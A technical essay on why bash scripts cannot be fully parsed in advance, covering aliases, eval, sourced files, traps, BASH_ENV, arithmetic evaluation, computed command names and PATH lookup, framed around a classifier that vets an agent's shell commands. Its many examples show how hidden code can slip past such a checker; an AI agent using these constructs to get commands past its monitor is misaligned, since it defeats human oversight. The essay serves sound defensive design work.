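Jeannerod and colleagues argue that a lexer would have to decide whether an arbitrary program `./foo` succeeds, which is impossible. This argument conflates two obstacles, undecidability and missing information. The program `./foo` is a separate file whose contents aren't in the script, and its result may depend on the time, another file or a server. The same script can therefore have different parse trees on different days, so even a program that could solve the halting problem couldn't determine the tree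 from the script's text.

An infinite family of questions is "undecidable" when each has a definite answer but no single method answers them all. A single script is never undecidable in this sense. For example, if a script's last line is always a loop, a program that always prints "loop" gives the right answer for that script, though not for every script.

Chu's essay suggests two replacements for the test on the number of arguments, and the script's text can determine the result of only one of them. That one is an interpreter for a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. If the machine and its input are written into the script, the text determines the result, but no method can predict the result for every machine. The other replacement is a function that measures the network delay to Google. This needs hardly any computation, but the delay cannot be worked out from the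 text. The result of Chu's published script is also not determined by its text, because it depends on how many arguments the user passes.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A classifier can often resolve an undetermined case with more information, such as the arguments, the current aliases, or whether a given file exists. One fact is enough for Chu's script. The classifier could even read the file `./foo`, if nothing changes the file before bash runs it, but it would then have to predict what an arbitrary program will do, which is the halting problem. More facts don't help with that, so the classifier must either restrict the scripts it accepts or be allowed to answer "unknown".

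### Why a parser can't just return every possible tree

If a parser can't tell which tree bash will build, it could perhaps return all the candidates. This works for Chu's assignment, which has two readings, and for the script with `maybe`, where both possible aliases are in the text. A classifier could approve the script only if both readings were acceptable, so it would never miss an unacceptable one. It would sometimes reject an acceptable script, because the unacceptable reading might never occur, and the reduction shows that no program can always detect this.

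Aliases defeat this approach when their text isn't in the script:

```
alias maybe="$(./foo)"
maybe notes.txt
```

Here the alias is whatever `./foo` prints. Since an alias can hold any shell syntax, the second line could be a simple command, a pipeline, a loop or an error, and the number of possible parse trees is unlimited. If the alias leaves a quote open, it also changes how the lines below are parsed.

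If a script runs `alias "$(./foo)"`, the output of `./foo` supplies the alias's name as well as its text. Any unquoted command name after this line might then be an alias, including `echo` or `cd`. The parser could still correctly return "anything at all", but a classifier can't do much with that answer except refuse the script or ask for a review.

### What the result leaves possible

Even though no program can parse every bash script in advance, nearly all the scripts that people write could still be easy to parse. Jeannerod and colleagues point out that lexical analysis becomes decidable again if scripts may use `alias` only at the top level, outside any control structure. The parser can then keep its own table of aliases and update it at each definition, without running anything else. Their parser, Morbig, takes this approach, and both uses of `alias` in their Debian scripts were at the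 top level.

The restriction must also require alias definitions to be literal text. `alias maybe="$(./foo)"` can stand at the top level, but a parser can't update its alias table without the output of `./foo`. If every definition is both unconditional and literal, the parser always has the right table for the next line, assuming it started with the right one.

This removes only one source of the problem. A bash parser needs a similar rule for `extglob` and the other options that change parsing, and a separate rule for arrays if it analyses subscripts. Chu's OSH requires quotes around literal keys, so the parser can distinguish strings from variables regardless of the kind of array. Each of these rules makes the language slightly less flexible so that it can be parsed unambiguously.

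Other problems in program analysis are also undecidable. *Definition and Implementation of a Points-To Analysis for C-like Languages* (2008) examines whether two expressions in a C program can refer to the same place in memory. This is undecidable, again by reduction from the halting problem, but the paper still develops an analysis for it. Such an analysis may report that two expressions could refer to the same place when they never do.

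Jeannerod and Treinen found something similar with `local`, the command that makes a variable private to a shell function. A function can run `local` inside an `if`, so in principle no program can always tell whether a variable is private. But of the 2,416 uses of `local` they counted in Debian's scripts, 2,136 (88%) were in a function but outside any branch, so in most cases a program doesn't have to predict the outcome of an `if`. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that shell scripts can and should be analyzed before they run, as programs in other mainstream languages are.

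A parser can also check itself whether a script stays within the restrictions. It can read the script line by line and stop at the first `alias` or `shopt` that is inside a control structure or has computed arguments. But this works only if every such command appears in the parse tree, and a script can assemble the text of an `alias` command as it runs and pass it to `eval`.

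## Eval, sourced files and other text that becomes code

`eval` is the best known of several features that make bash parse data as code while a script runs. The data may be a variable's value, the contents of another file or the output of a program. A parser that has only the script can correctly identify a call to `eval` with one argument, but it may be unable to determine which commands that call will run.

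### How eval works

Bash at first treats a call to the `eval` builtin like any other simple command, expanding the words and passing the resulting arguments to the builtin. `eval` then joins its arguments with spaces into one string and returns it to the shell as input. Debian's *eval.def*, from the bash 5.3 source code, does this in a single line of C. Bash then processes the string like a line of a script, with alias expansion, parsing and another round of expansion.

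The Open Group's *eval*, the POSIX page on the command, has a harmless example:

```
foo=10 x=foo
y='$'$x
echo $y
eval y='$'$x
echo $y
```

The first `echo` prints `$foo` and the second prints `10`. On the second line of the script, bash puts a literal dollar sign in front of the value of `x` and stores the result, `$foo`, in `y`. It doesn't expand that result again. The `eval` line contains the same text, but bash processes it twice:

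| Stage | Text | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| As written | `eval y='$'$x` | a simple command of two words |
| After the first expansion | `eval` and `y=$foo` | an argument list |
| What `eval` passes to the parser | `y=$foo` | an assignment with no command name |
| After the second expansion | `y=10` | the same assignment |

A parser that stops at the first row finds a command with an argument and misses the assignment, which changes the shell state.

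Quotes protect a value only the first time bash parses a command, and `eval` makes bash parse it again. If `f` holds `old notes.txt`, then `ls "$f"` gives `ls` one argument, but `eval ls "$f"` gives it two. Bash removes the quotes before `eval` builds its string, so the parser receives `ls old notes.txt`. A semicolon in the value would start a new command. Writing `eval 'ls "$f"'` avoids the problem because the single quotes delay the expansion of `$f` until after `eval` has parsed the string.

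*The eval builtin command* describes `eval` as similar to running `bash -c` from a script, except that `eval` runs the code in the current shell and `bash -c` starts a child process. Code run by `eval` can therefore change the script's variables, functions, aliases and current directory. Both commands hide code in an argument, as does `python -c`, whose code needs a Python parser.

### Constant, constructed and unknown strings

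Jeannerod and colleagues argue that a parser cannot know statically what `eval` will run, because the script constructs the command during execution. This is generally true, but it depends largely on where the string passed to `eval` comes from.

The easiest case is a constant string, as in `eval 'cd build && make'`. A classifier can remove the quotes, join the words and parse the result, under the same assumptions about aliases and options as for any other line at that point. The string in `eval 'ls "$f"'` is also constant. Even if the value of `f` is unknown, it can affect only the arguments of `ls`, as it would without `eval`.

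A script can also build the string from constants:

```
target=test
if [ -f Makefile ]; then tool=make; else tool=ninja; fi
eval "$tool $target"
```

The last line runs either `make test` or `ninja test`. A classifier can approve the line without checking whether `Makefile` exists if it can parse both strings and would approve both. This is harder when a loop adds to the string on each pass, because the number of possible strings may be unlimited.

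If the string comes from a user, a network connection or another program, the script's text may say almost nothing about it. Many set-up instructions contain this line:

```
eval "$(ssh-agent -s)"
```

In `eval "$(ssh-agent)"`, `ssh-agent`, a program that holds keys for remote logins, prints a few shell commands that set variables. `eval` runs them in the current shell so that it keeps those variables. The line is normally harmless, but only someone who knows what `ssh-agent` prints can tell. A classifier that approves the line therefore relies on `ssh-agent` to print safe commands. When the string comes from a file, the classifier can at least read the file in advance, as long as the file doesn't change before bash reads it.

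Fixed text around an unknown value does little to narrow down what `eval` will run. In `eval "echo $name"`, the string starts with `echo`, but the value of `name` may contain operators that add any number of other commands. If `name` is known to contain only letters and digits, the classifier can treat the string as a single call to `echo`.

### What string analysis can recover

A program analysis can work out the possible strings by abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of sets of values, such as "a number between 1 and 10", instead of actual values. In *SEA*, Arceri, Dalla Preda and colleagues (2017) used finite automata to describe sets of strings. A finite automaton is a diagram of states and transitions that accepts some strings and rejects others, so a small one can describe an infinite set.

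When SEA reaches a call that executes a string, it already has an automaton that accepts every value the string could have, and perhaps some it couldn't. It discards strings containing text that cannot be part of a valid statement. It then turns the rest into an ordinary program, with random choices where the strings differ and a loop of random length where they repeat, and analyses this program in place of the call. Arceri and colleagues prove that the generated program covers everything the original string could do, at least for safety properties, which say that something bad never happens.

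They compared SEA with TAJS, a static analyser for JavaScript, on more than 100 small programs. The results fell into three groups:

| How the program obtains the string | TAJS | SEA |
|---|---|---|
| It assigns a constant | recovers the exact code | recovers the exact code |
| It picks one of two constants, depending on a number | stops with an error | recovers both, as a choice |
| A loop adds the same statement twice | stops with an error | recovers the statement, repeated one or more times |

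TAJS tracks a string only while it has a single known value. Once there are two possible values, it records only that the variable holds a string, and it cannot continue when the program executes that string. SEA keeps both values. With the loop, SEA loses the number of repetitions because it merges similar states of the automaton so that the analysis finishes. The program it generates may therefore run forever, although the original does not. Users can reduce the merging, but this makes the analysis slower.

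SEA describes an unknown input with an automaton that accepts every string. It can still track what the program does to the input, such as adding a character or cutting out a part, where TAJS would stop. But an automaton that accepts every string also accepts every command, so it is of little use to a classifier.

Strings that execute other strings are another difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, a variable holds an instruction to execute that same variable, so the program never ends. SEA guarantees a sound result only up to a chosen depth of nesting, though the paper outlines a way to remove the limit by treating deeper levels very coarsely. TAJS's developers set its limit to one, reasoning that programmers rarely nest `eval`.

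How much this matters depends on what people use `eval` for. Richards and colleagues, in a study of JavaScript that Arceri and colleagues cite, found that `eval` was widespread but that ordinary code could often replace it. That finding inspired the part of TAJS that replaces `eval` automatically when its argument is constant. Some uses in bash are just as easy to replace. Instead of the `eval` in the POSIX example above, an agent could write `y=${!x}`, which reads the variable whose name is in `x` without parsing its value as a command.

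SEA's method would be much harder to apply to bash. SEA analyses a toy language with no procedures or objects, whose basic string operations are adding a character and cutting out a part. Bash scripts also change text by word splitting and wildcards, and often by running programs such as `sed`. Without a model of `sed`, an analysis would have to assume its output could be any string.

There is also a difference in what happens to invalid strings. In SEA's language, a string that isn't a valid program does nothing, so the analysis can throw it away. Bash works through a string of several lines piece by piece, as it does a script:

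```
eval 'echo one
fi'
```

This prints `one` before bash reports a syntax error at `fi`, so an analyser that discarded the whole string as invalid would miss a command that runs. An analyser would also need to know which aliases and options were in effect for each possible string.

A choice between two constants is the case that transfers best to bash. A classifier could track a few possible values for each variable and check every resulting string, without using automata. It could not analyze most loops or most text from outside the script.

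### Sourced files

The `.` command, also called `source`, reads a file and runs its contents in the current shell. A comment in GNU's *source.def* explains that bash can't use a subshell for this, because the file may assign variables that the calling script needs. People also run shell files as separate processes, and the two are easy to confuse:

| | `. ./setup.sh` | `bash ./setup.sh` |
|---|---|---|
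| Changes to files on disk | remain | remain |
| New variables, functions and aliases | remain in the calling shell | disappear with the child process |
| `cd` in the file | moves the calling shell | moves only the child |
| `exit` in the file | ends the calling shell | ends only the child |
| Variables the file can read | all of the caller's | only those the caller exported |

`bash ./setup.sh` and `. ./setup.sh` both run code that isn't in the command the classifier examines. The first leaves the calling shell's aliases, functions and options unchanged, so the classifier can still parse the next line. The second can change any of them, for example by defining a function called `ls` or turning on `extglob`, so the classifier can't be sure of them unless it has analysed the file.

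A classifier has to find a sourced file before it can analyse it. In `. "$config_dir/$project.sh"`, the path depends on two variables. A fixed name can be ambiguous too. According to GNU, if the name contains no slash, bash searches the directories in `PATH`, and outside POSIX mode it tries the current directory only if that search fails. So `. setup.sh` may load a different file from `. ./setup.sh`, even when the current directory contains a `setup.sh`. Bash 5.3 adds a `-p` option that lets a script supply its own list of directories to search.

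The file may also change between the check and the run, or not exist yet at the time of the check. Python programmers often use a line like this to create a separate environment for a project and switch to it:

```
python3 -m venv env && . env/bin/activate
```

The first command creates the file that the second one runs, so the file usually doesn't exist yet when a classifier receives the line. Running the file changes `PATH`, so `python` and `pip` on later lines refer to different programs, and defines a function called `deactivate`. Someone who knows the tool can predict these effects, but they don't follow from the text of the line.

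According to GNU's *evalfile.c*, when bash runs the `.` command, it opens the sourced file, reads all of it into memory and closes it before parsing it. Changes made after bash reads the file don't affect the current call, so the risk is that the file changes after the classifier reads it but before bash does. One way to prevent this is to make bash read a copy of the checked text that nothing else can modify. This doesn't work if the "file" is a pipe carrying a running program's output, because the text doesn't exist until the program writes it.

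### Traps, prompts and start-up files

Bash stores a trap as text until the event that triggers it. Scripts often use traps to clean up:

```
tmp=draft.txt
trap 'echo "removing $tmp"' EXIT
tmp=final.txt
```

When the shell exits, this prints "removing final.txt", because bash doesn't parse or expand the text in single quotes until then. With `trap "echo removing $tmp" EXIT` on the second line, it would print "removing draft.txt". Bash expands `$tmp` inside the double quotes when it runs `trap`, then parses the resulting text at exit, much as it does with `eval`.

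In their formal description of the POSIX shell, Greenberg and Blatt store each function as a parsed command but each trap as a string. Bash can therefore report a syntax error in a function when it reads the definition, but it doesn't detect one in a trap until the trap runs. An alias that a script defines after setting a trap can still change what the trap does.

Besides signals from other processes, GNU's manual lists four events that can trigger a trap:

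- `EXIT`: the shell is about to exit.
- `ERR`: a command fails, with exceptions such as a command that serves as the test of an `if`.
- `RETURN`: a function or a sourced file finishes.
- `DEBUG`: bash is about to run a simple command, or one of several kinds of compound command such as a `for` loop.

The `DEBUG` trap matters most for a classifier that guards a long-lived shell. Once an agent sets one, bash runs the trap's text before every later top-level command, so approving `ls` also approves the trap. A sourced file can set a `DEBUG` trap too, and the trap normally stays in force after the file ends.

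Bash also treats the values of certain variables as code. According to GNU's documentation, an interactive shell runs each element of `PROMPT_COMMAND` as if the user had typed it, just before displaying its main prompt. By default, bash also expands the prompt strings, running any command substitutions in them. This can happen in scripts too, because when a script turns on tracing, bash expands one of these strings, `PS4`, and prints it before each command.

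`BASH_ENV` affects shells that haven't started yet. Bash expands its value and then behaves as if it ran this code, which GNU gives, except that it doesn't search `PATH` for the file:

```
if [ -n "$BASH_ENV" ]; then . "$BASH_ENV"; fi
```

`BASH_ENV=setup.sh bash build.sh` runs `setup.sh` and then `build.sh`, although it looks like it runs only one script. If a shell exports `BASH_ENV`, any bash script started by a program it later runs will also load the file. A non-interactive bash started under the name `sh` ignores `BASH_ENV`.

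A system can remove these variables from the environment before it starts the agent's shell, but the agent can set them again in its own commands. A classifier that approves every assignment would miss this. The classifier needs a list of variables whose values bash may run, and it should treat an assignment to any of them as code.

### When a number is an expression

Arithmetic is the least obvious place where bash evaluates data. The expansions that bash performs inside `$((...))` before calculating include command substitution, as GNU's *Arithmetic Expansion* explains, but those commands are visible in the script. When bash finds a variable name without a dollar sign, however, it evaluates the variable's value as an expression of its own. git.hyperreal.coffee's *arith expr* gives this example:

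```
test=string
string=3
echo $((test))
```

The value of `test` is the word `string`. Bash evaluates that as an expression, finds that it is the name of another variable, and prints `3`. The value can also contain operators:

```
n='2+3'
echo $((n * 2)) $(($n * 2))
```

This prints `10 8`. For `n`, bash evaluates `2+3` separately and doubles the result. For `$n`, it inserts the text first and then calculates `2+3 * 2`.

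Like the subscript in Chu's script, such an expression can contain an assignment, so reading a "number" can change another variable. The expression can also refer to an array element, and bash may expand the text between the square brackets, including any command substitution there. So a script that does arithmetic on text from an untrusted source may run a command contained in that text, even if the script has no `eval` and puts quotes in all the usual places. Bash's `array_expand_once` option stops it from evaluating some subscripts more than once, but GNU's manual lists the option as off by default.

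The same rules apply outside `$((...))`: GNU lists the `((...))` command, the `let` builtin and variables declared as integers with `declare -i`. After `declare -i n`, the assignment `n=$text` evaluates the text as an expression, so the effect of an assignment can depend on a declaration many lines earlier. Bash also evaluates both sides of a numerical comparison such as `[[ $a -eq $b ]]` as arithmetic expressions.

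A classifier doesn't have to reject all arithmetic for this reason. In `count=4; echo $((count + 1))`, the script itself sets `count` to a number. If `count` comes from a file or another program's output, the classifier needs some evidence that it contains only digits, such as an earlier test that exits the script if it finds any other character.

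## Computed command names, functions and command substitution

Bash parses `$tool status` as a simple command of two words before it looks up the value of `tool`. But the first word supplies the command name, so the text alone doesn't show which program will run.

### Names that bash computes

According to the Bash Reference Manual's *Simple Command Expansion*, bash expands the words of a simple command and then takes the first word that remains as the command name. The others become its arguments. Since an expansion can produce one word, several or none, the same line can run quite different commands:

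| Value of `tool` | `$tool status` | `"$tool" status` |
|---|---|---|
| `git` | runs `git` with `status` | does the same |
| `git -C build` | runs `git` with `-C`, `build` and `status` | looks for a program called `git -C build` |
| empty | runs `status` | looks for a program with an empty name |

With the value `git -C build`, a single variable supplies the command name and its first two arguments.

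Script authors deliberately use variables that can expand to nothing. In `$run rm -r build`, `run` might be set to `echo` for a dry run that only prints the command, and left empty to execute it. A classifier that treats `rm` as the command name is right only when `run` is empty.

Wildcards can supply names too. If `./install-*.sh` matches two files, bash runs the first and passes it the second as an argument.

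Bash recognises keywords, aliases and assignments before it expands variables, which limits what a computed name can do. If `word` holds `if`, then bash treats `$word true` as a call to a program named `if`. If `setting` holds `CC=gcc`, then bash treats `$setting make` as a call to a program named `CC=gcc`. So a computed name cannot open a loop or start a second command on the line.

A computed command name can be the name of a builtin. If `tool` holds `cd`, the line `$tool status` changes the shell's directory. If it holds `alias` or `shopt`, the line can change how bash parses the lines below, and if it holds `eval`, bash parses the arguments as code. A classifier that can't determine the name therefore has to treat the shell state as unknown from that point on. Parentheses limit the effect slightly, because `($tool status)` runs in a subshell, a copy of the shell whose variables, aliases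 and directory are discarded when it ends, though any changes to files remain.

Some builtins also affect how bash expands their arguments. `export`, which passes variables on to child processes, takes assignments as arguments, and bash doesn't split their values into words:

```
text='one two=2'
export note=$text
command export note=$text
```

The second line sets `note` to `one two=2`. On the third line, the builtin `command` runs `export` while ignoring any function of that name. *Bash POSIX Mode* explains that outside POSIX mode, `export` loses its special treatment when `command` precedes it. Bash then splits the value, so the line sets `note` to `one` and a new variable, `two`, to `2`. In POSIX mode, both lines do the same thing.

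A command substitution can also stand in the command position. In `$(./choose) build`, bash runs `./choose` and takes the first word of its output as the command name. If `./choose` prints nothing, the name is `build`. If no words remain, as on the left of `&&` in `$(test -f Makefile) && make`, bash uses the exit status of the substitution, so `make` runs only if `Makefile` exists. To handle this case, Greenberg and Blatt keep a flag in their formal description of the shell that records whether a substitution has run.

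A classifier can sometimes work out a computed name. After `tool=make`, for example, `$tool test` gives the argument list `make`, `test`, provided nothing changes the variable in between. The classifier still has to find out what `make` refers to.

### What a literal name refers to

GNU's *Command Search and Execution* gives the order in which bash looks up a name that contains no slash:

1. a function with that name;
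2. a builtin;
3. a program whose location bash remembers from an earlier search;
4. an executable file with that name in one of the directories listed in `PATH`, searched in order.

So even `ls -l` can run different things, depending on what happened earlier in the same shell:

| Earlier event | What `ls -l` runs |
|---|---|
| nothing unusual | the usual program, such as `/bin/ls` |
| a start-up file defined a function called `ls` | the function |
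| a script put `/work/bin` first in `PATH`, and that directory has its own `ls` | `/work/bin/ls` |
| a script tied the name `ls` to `/work/bin/ls` with the `hash` builtin | `/work/bin/ls`, although `PATH` is unchanged |

The parse tree and the argument list, `ls` and `-l`, are the same in every row. Only the identity of the program differs.

If the whole search fails, bash checks for a function called `command_not_found_handle` and, if there is one, calls it with the original command and arguments. Some Linux distributions define one that suggests a package to install. When bash finds an executable file that isn't in a format the system can run, it treats the file as a shell script and executes the commands in it.

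In *Unix Shell Programming*, Greenberg, Kallas and Vasilakis (2021) describe the fact that any simple command can start an arbitrary program with unknown behaviour as both the shell's main virtue and a main obstacle to analysis. In their example, `grep $PWD -in ~/.*shrc`, the command name is literal, but the arguments depend on the current directory, the home directory and the files there. It is unsound to assume that this state will be the same when the command runs, but assuming the worst about all of it makes the analysis useless.

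### Functions that replace familiar commands

People often wrap a familiar command in a function of the same name:

```
cd() { builtin cd "$@" && ls; }
```

After this definition, `cd build` changes directory and lists the files there. The word `builtin` makes bash skip functions. Without it, `cd` would call itself forever. Writing `\cd build` still calls the function, because the backslash prevents alias expansion but not function lookup.

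According to GNU's *Shell Functions*, a function's name outside POSIX mode can be any unquoted word without a dollar sign, so it can be `eval` or `exit`. In POSIX mode, bash finds the 16 builtins listed in GNU's *Special Builtins* before any function. These include `eval`, `exit`, `export`, `source`, `trap` and `unset`. `cd`, `alias` and `command` are not on the list, so a function can replace them in either mode. `command ls` therefore reliably bypasses a function called `ls` only if `command` is still the builtin.

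POSIX mode also changes what these 16 builtins leave behind:

```
dir=build :
echo "$dir"
```

The builtin `:` does nothing. In default mode, the assignment in front of it lasts only for that command, so if `dir` was unset before, the second line prints an empty line. In POSIX mode, the assignment persists and the second line prints `build`. A classifier that assumes the wrong mode would get the arguments of later commands wrong, even though each line parses the same way in both modes.

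In its default mode, bash lets a script define and call a function named `/usr/bin/cc`, the path of the C compiler. Few people do this, but it means that the classifier can't tell whether a full path will run a program unless it knows which functions exist. In *require support for path separator in function and alias names*, Schütz-Schmuck (2012) asked the Austin Group to make shells accept slashes in function names, so that developers could intercept calls to the compiler without administrator rights. The group refused, saying that existing scripts rely on the slash to reach the intended program and that the standard applies functions only to names without one. Ramey (2023), replying to a report called *unset does not remove functions like a[b] unless -f is specified*, proposed enforcing that rule in bash's POSIX mode but said that default mode would behave as before.

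When a function's definition is in the script, a classifier can analyse its body. The body's variables may still depend on who calls it:

```
clean() { rm -r "$dir"; }
release() { local dir=build; clean; }
dir=src
release
clean
```

`release` calls `clean`, which deletes `build`. The last line also calls `clean`, but there it deletes `src`. Bash uses what GNU calls dynamic scoping, which means a function can use the local variables of the function that called it. In most other languages, `clean` would use the outer `dir` both times. To find the argument list of `rm`, a classifier has to follow each chain of calls separately.

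A function's definition can also be missing from the script. `export -f` passes a function to every bash that the shell starts, directly or through other programs:

```
make() { echo "make $*"; }
export -f make
bash build.sh
```

If the parent shell exports a function named `make` that only prints a message, a bash script `build.sh` containing `make test` prints that message and builds nothing. A reader who sees only `build.sh` can't tell that this will happen. Bash passes the function on by storing its text in an environment variable, which the new shell parses as it starts. Shellshock, a flaw in this step discovered in 2014, let bash run commands placed after the end of the function. The flaw was fixed long ago, but new shells still import functions this way. A classifier's assumptions about the shell's starting state therefore matter even for a script with no definitions of its own.

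The list of builtins can change too, because the `enable` command turns them on and off. As of bash 5.2, `enable name` also tries to load a builtin of that name from a file if bash doesn't have one (Ramey, 2022, *Bash-5.2 Release available*).

### `PATH` and remembered locations

If no function or builtin has the command's name, the program that runs depends on `PATH` and on which files exist in its directories. A script can change `PATH`, as the activation script of a Python virtual environment does. If `PATH` contains a relative directory such as `.`, `cd` can also change which program a name refers to. According to *NEWS 5.3*, bash 5.3 treats an empty `PATH` as the current directory, so clearing the variable doesn't stop bash from finding programs there.

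A name can also come to run a different program while `PATH` stays the same. Suppose `PATH` lists `env/bin` before `/usr/bin`, and an agent installs a new program called `lint` in `env/bin`. A new shell will run that program. But a shell that has already run `/usr/bin/lint` will keep running it, because bash saves the locations of programs it has run in a table and searches `PATH` only for names that aren't in the table. A classifier that searches `PATH` itself would identify the wrong program for the older shell.

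Users can edit bash's table of remembered command locations. O'Reilly's *hash* describes one option of the `hash` builtin that ties a chosen file to a command name, as in the last row of the table, for `ls`, and another that clears all the entries. If someone deletes a remembered program, bash by default tries the old location and fails. In POSIX mode, or with `checkhash` on, it searches `PATH` again and may run a different file with the same name.

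`command -p` searches a default list of directories to be sure of finding the standard programs. Before version 5.2, though, bash checked its table of remembered locations first, so even `command -p` could run a program from elsewhere. A classifier that treats `command -p` as a guarantee of running the standard program must account for the version of bash that will run it.

### Command substitution: the inner command

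In `rm $(cat list.txt)`, a classifier can parse and check the inner command, `cat list.txt`, like any other command. But bash builds the arguments of `rm` from the output of `cat`, which is not in the text.

Commands inside nested substitutions are as easy to find as those inside a single one. The Free Software Foundation's *parse.y*, the source code of bash 5.3's parser, shows that when bash reads `$(`, it calls the whole parser again for the text inside. If that text contains another substitution, the parser calls itself again, to any depth.

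Bash didn't always work like this. Ramey's release notes date the change to version 5.2, of September 2022; it replaced "ad-hoc parsing" that bash had used until then. The code was more than a year old by that time, as the change had entered the development version in June 2021 with the note *command substitution parsing now calls the parser recursively*. The difference is visible when the inner command contains an error:

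```
echo checking; echo $(fi)
```

Bash versions before 5.2 print `checking` and then report a syntax error. Since 5.2, bash finds the stray `fi` while reading the line and runs neither command.

Bash converts the parse tree of a command substitution back into text, stores the text as part of the outer word and parses it again when it runs the substitution. This second parse lets default bash wait until then to expand aliases. According to a comment in *parse.y*, POSIX mode can't wait because the standard requires the shell to consider aliases when it looks for the closing parenthesis. So the inner text is visible, but its structure can be hidden for the same reasons as that of any other line.

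The older notation, with backquotes, needs more care. These two lines do the same thing:

```
echo $(basename $(dirname $PWD))
echo `basename \`dirname $PWD\``
```

For the second line, bash first looks only for the closing backquote and parses the contents later. GNU's *Command Substitution* explains that a backslash inside backquotes is an ordinary character unless it is followed by a dollar sign, a backquote or another backslash. A classifier has to remove one layer of these backslashes before it can parse the inner command, and another layer for each further level of nesting.

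Bash runs the inner command in a subshell, so that command cannot change the main shell's working directory, aliases or functions. For example, `echo $(cd build; pwd)` prints the path of `build` but leaves the main shell in its original directory.

Bash 5.3 added a form without that guarantee. OMG! Ubuntu (2025) calls it the headline addition of the release, which came out in July 2025. `${ command; }` captures output in the same way but runs the command in the current shell. Suppose the shell is in `/work`:

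```
echo "$PWD" "${ cd build; pwd; }" "$PWD"
```

This prints `/work /work/build /work/build`. Bash expands the words from left to right, so the `cd` in the middle takes effect before bash expands the second `$PWD`. With `$(cd build; pwd)` instead, the last word would be `/work`. In the new form, an `exit` inside the braces ends the whole shell. A variant, `${| command; }`, inserts the value that the command leaves in the variable `REPLY`, while any printed output goes to standard output as usual. A classifier built for bash 5.2 might treat either form as an invalid variable expansion and miss the commands inside.

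### Command substitution: the output

Bash removes the newlines at the end of a command substitution's output and inserts the rest into the outer command. Like a variable's value, the output can change the outer command's arguments but not its structure, unless that command is something like `eval`.

Quoting a command substitution limits how much its output can change the command. `rm $(cat list.txt)` may give `rm` any number of arguments, including none, because bash splits the output into words and expands wildcards in it. `rm "$(cat list.txt)"` always gives `rm` exactly one argument, but the text of that argument is still unknown before the script runs and could be any file name or an option.

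An updater for the game platform Steam on Linux shows what can happen when the output is empty. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, reduce the script to two commands:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*
```

The first line is meant to find the directory that contains the script. `$0` holds the path used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` removes everything from the last slash on. If the user starts the script as `~/.steam/upd.sh`, this leaves the directory, `cd` succeeds and `echo` prints its full path. If the user starts it as plain `upd.sh`, there is no slash to remove, so `cd` fails because its argument is a file, and `echo` never runs. `STEAMROOT` is then empty, so `"$STEAMROOT"/*` becomes `/*`, and `rm` deletes everything on the system that the user has permission to delete, as happened to several people.

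A parser can find every command in both lines, and the quotes are in the right places. The danger comes entirely from one value, which depends on how the user started the script.

Sometimes an analysis can narrow down a command's output. Lazarek and colleagues use regular expressions as types that describe the possible lines of output. For example, `grep -oE '[0-9a-f]+'` prints only strings of hexadecimal digits, whatever its input. Words made from that output can't contain a slash or begin with a hyphen, so they can't be options or name files outside the current directory. The type for `cat list.txt` allows any text.

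### A nested example from the inside out

Suppose a project keeps a list of temporary files in `clean.list`, in its top directory, and an agent proposes this command to delete them:

```
rm $(cat $(git rev-parse --show-toplevel)/clean.list)
```

The innermost command gets the project's top directory from git. Its words are all literal, so the classifier has its full argument list. Suppose the command prints `/home/ann/site`.

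Bash attaches `/clean.list` to that output and runs `cat /home/ann/site/clean.list`. Before the command runs, the classifier can determine only that `cat` will receive at least one argument and that the last will end in `/clean.list`. If the directory were `/home/ann/my site`, bash would split the path at the space and `cat` would try to open two files, `/home/ann/my` and `site/clean.list`. If the agent weren't in a git project, git would print only an error message, which the substitution doesn't capture, and `cat` would try to open `/clean.list`.

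The output of `cat` then becomes the arguments of `rm`. If the file contains `a.tmp` and `b.tmp` on separate lines, bash runs `rm a.tmp b.tmp`. The classifier can't determine the number of arguments or their values from the command's text.

| Level | Known in advance | Unknown in advance |
|---|---|---|
| `git rev-parse --show-toplevel` | the whole argument list | the output |
| `cat` | the name; the end of the last argument | the rest of the path; the number of arguments; the output |
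| `rm` | the name | every argument, and how many there are |

The structure is certain at all three levels, assuming no aliases interfere, but the arguments become less certain with each step outwards. Quoting the inner substitution would fix the problem with spaces, but quoting the outer one as well would break the command, because `rm` would receive both filenames as one argument, separated by a newline.

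How much this uncertainty matters depends on the outer program. With `echo` in place of `rm`, a classifier could approve the line if it approved the two inner commands, because `echo` only prints its arguments. With `rm`, the decision depends on the missing arguments, which are unknown until the inner commands run.

### What each construct hides

The table sorts the constructs described so far by what a reader can't tell from the text. "Structure" is how text divides into commands or expressions. "Code text" is text that bash will parse as code but that doesn't appear in the line. "Program identity" is the function, builtin or file that a name refers to. The table lists each construct under what it hides directly, although hidden code can then change everything else.

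| What is hidden | Construct | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | alias | `maybe notes.txt` | the aliases in force when bash reads the line |
| Structure | `extglob`, POSIX mode and other parser switches | `!(true)` | the shell's settings at that moment |
| Structure | array subscript | `array[X=b+2*3]=c` | the kind of array |
| Structure | operator held in a variable | `$((1 + 2 $op 3))` | the value of `op` |
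| Code text | `eval`, `bash -c` | `eval "$text"` | the value of `text` |
| Code text | sourced file or separate script | `. ./setup.sh` | the file's contents when bash reads it |
| Code text | trap, `PROMPT_COMMAND`, prompt strings, `BASH_ENV` | `ls`, after someone sets a `DEBUG` trap | the stored text or the file it names |
| Code text | variable name in arithmetic | `$((n * 2))` | the value of `n` |
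| Program identity | function, defined earlier or inherited | `make test` | the functions in the shell |
| Program identity | `PATH` and remembered locations | `python app.py` | `PATH`, the table of locations and the files on disk |
| Program identity and arguments | computed command name | `$tool status` | the value of `tool`, then the lookup |
| Arguments | output of a command substitution | `rm $(cat list.txt)` | the output of the inner command |
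| Arguments | variable or wildcard | `rm $f *.tmp` | the value of `f` and the names of matching files |

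## How existing parsers handle what they cannot know

Editors, formatters and analysis tools have to parse bash without running it, but no program can do this correctly for every script. A parser can reject the scripts it can't handle, change the language, ignore the commands that cause the problem, or make an assumption about what it can't know. Some of these choices suit a classifier much better than others, because bash runs the script's text, not the classifier's parse tree.

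### Morbig accepts fewer scripts

Morbig, the parser that Jeannerod and colleagues tested on Debian's package scripts, allows alias definitions only at the top level of a script. According to its Debian manual page, *MORBIG(1)*, it reports an error if it finds `alias` or `unalias` inside a compound command. *Morbig* (Régis-Gianas and Jeannerod, 2018) describes the tool as a parser for a "well-defined and realistic subset" of the POSIX shell language.

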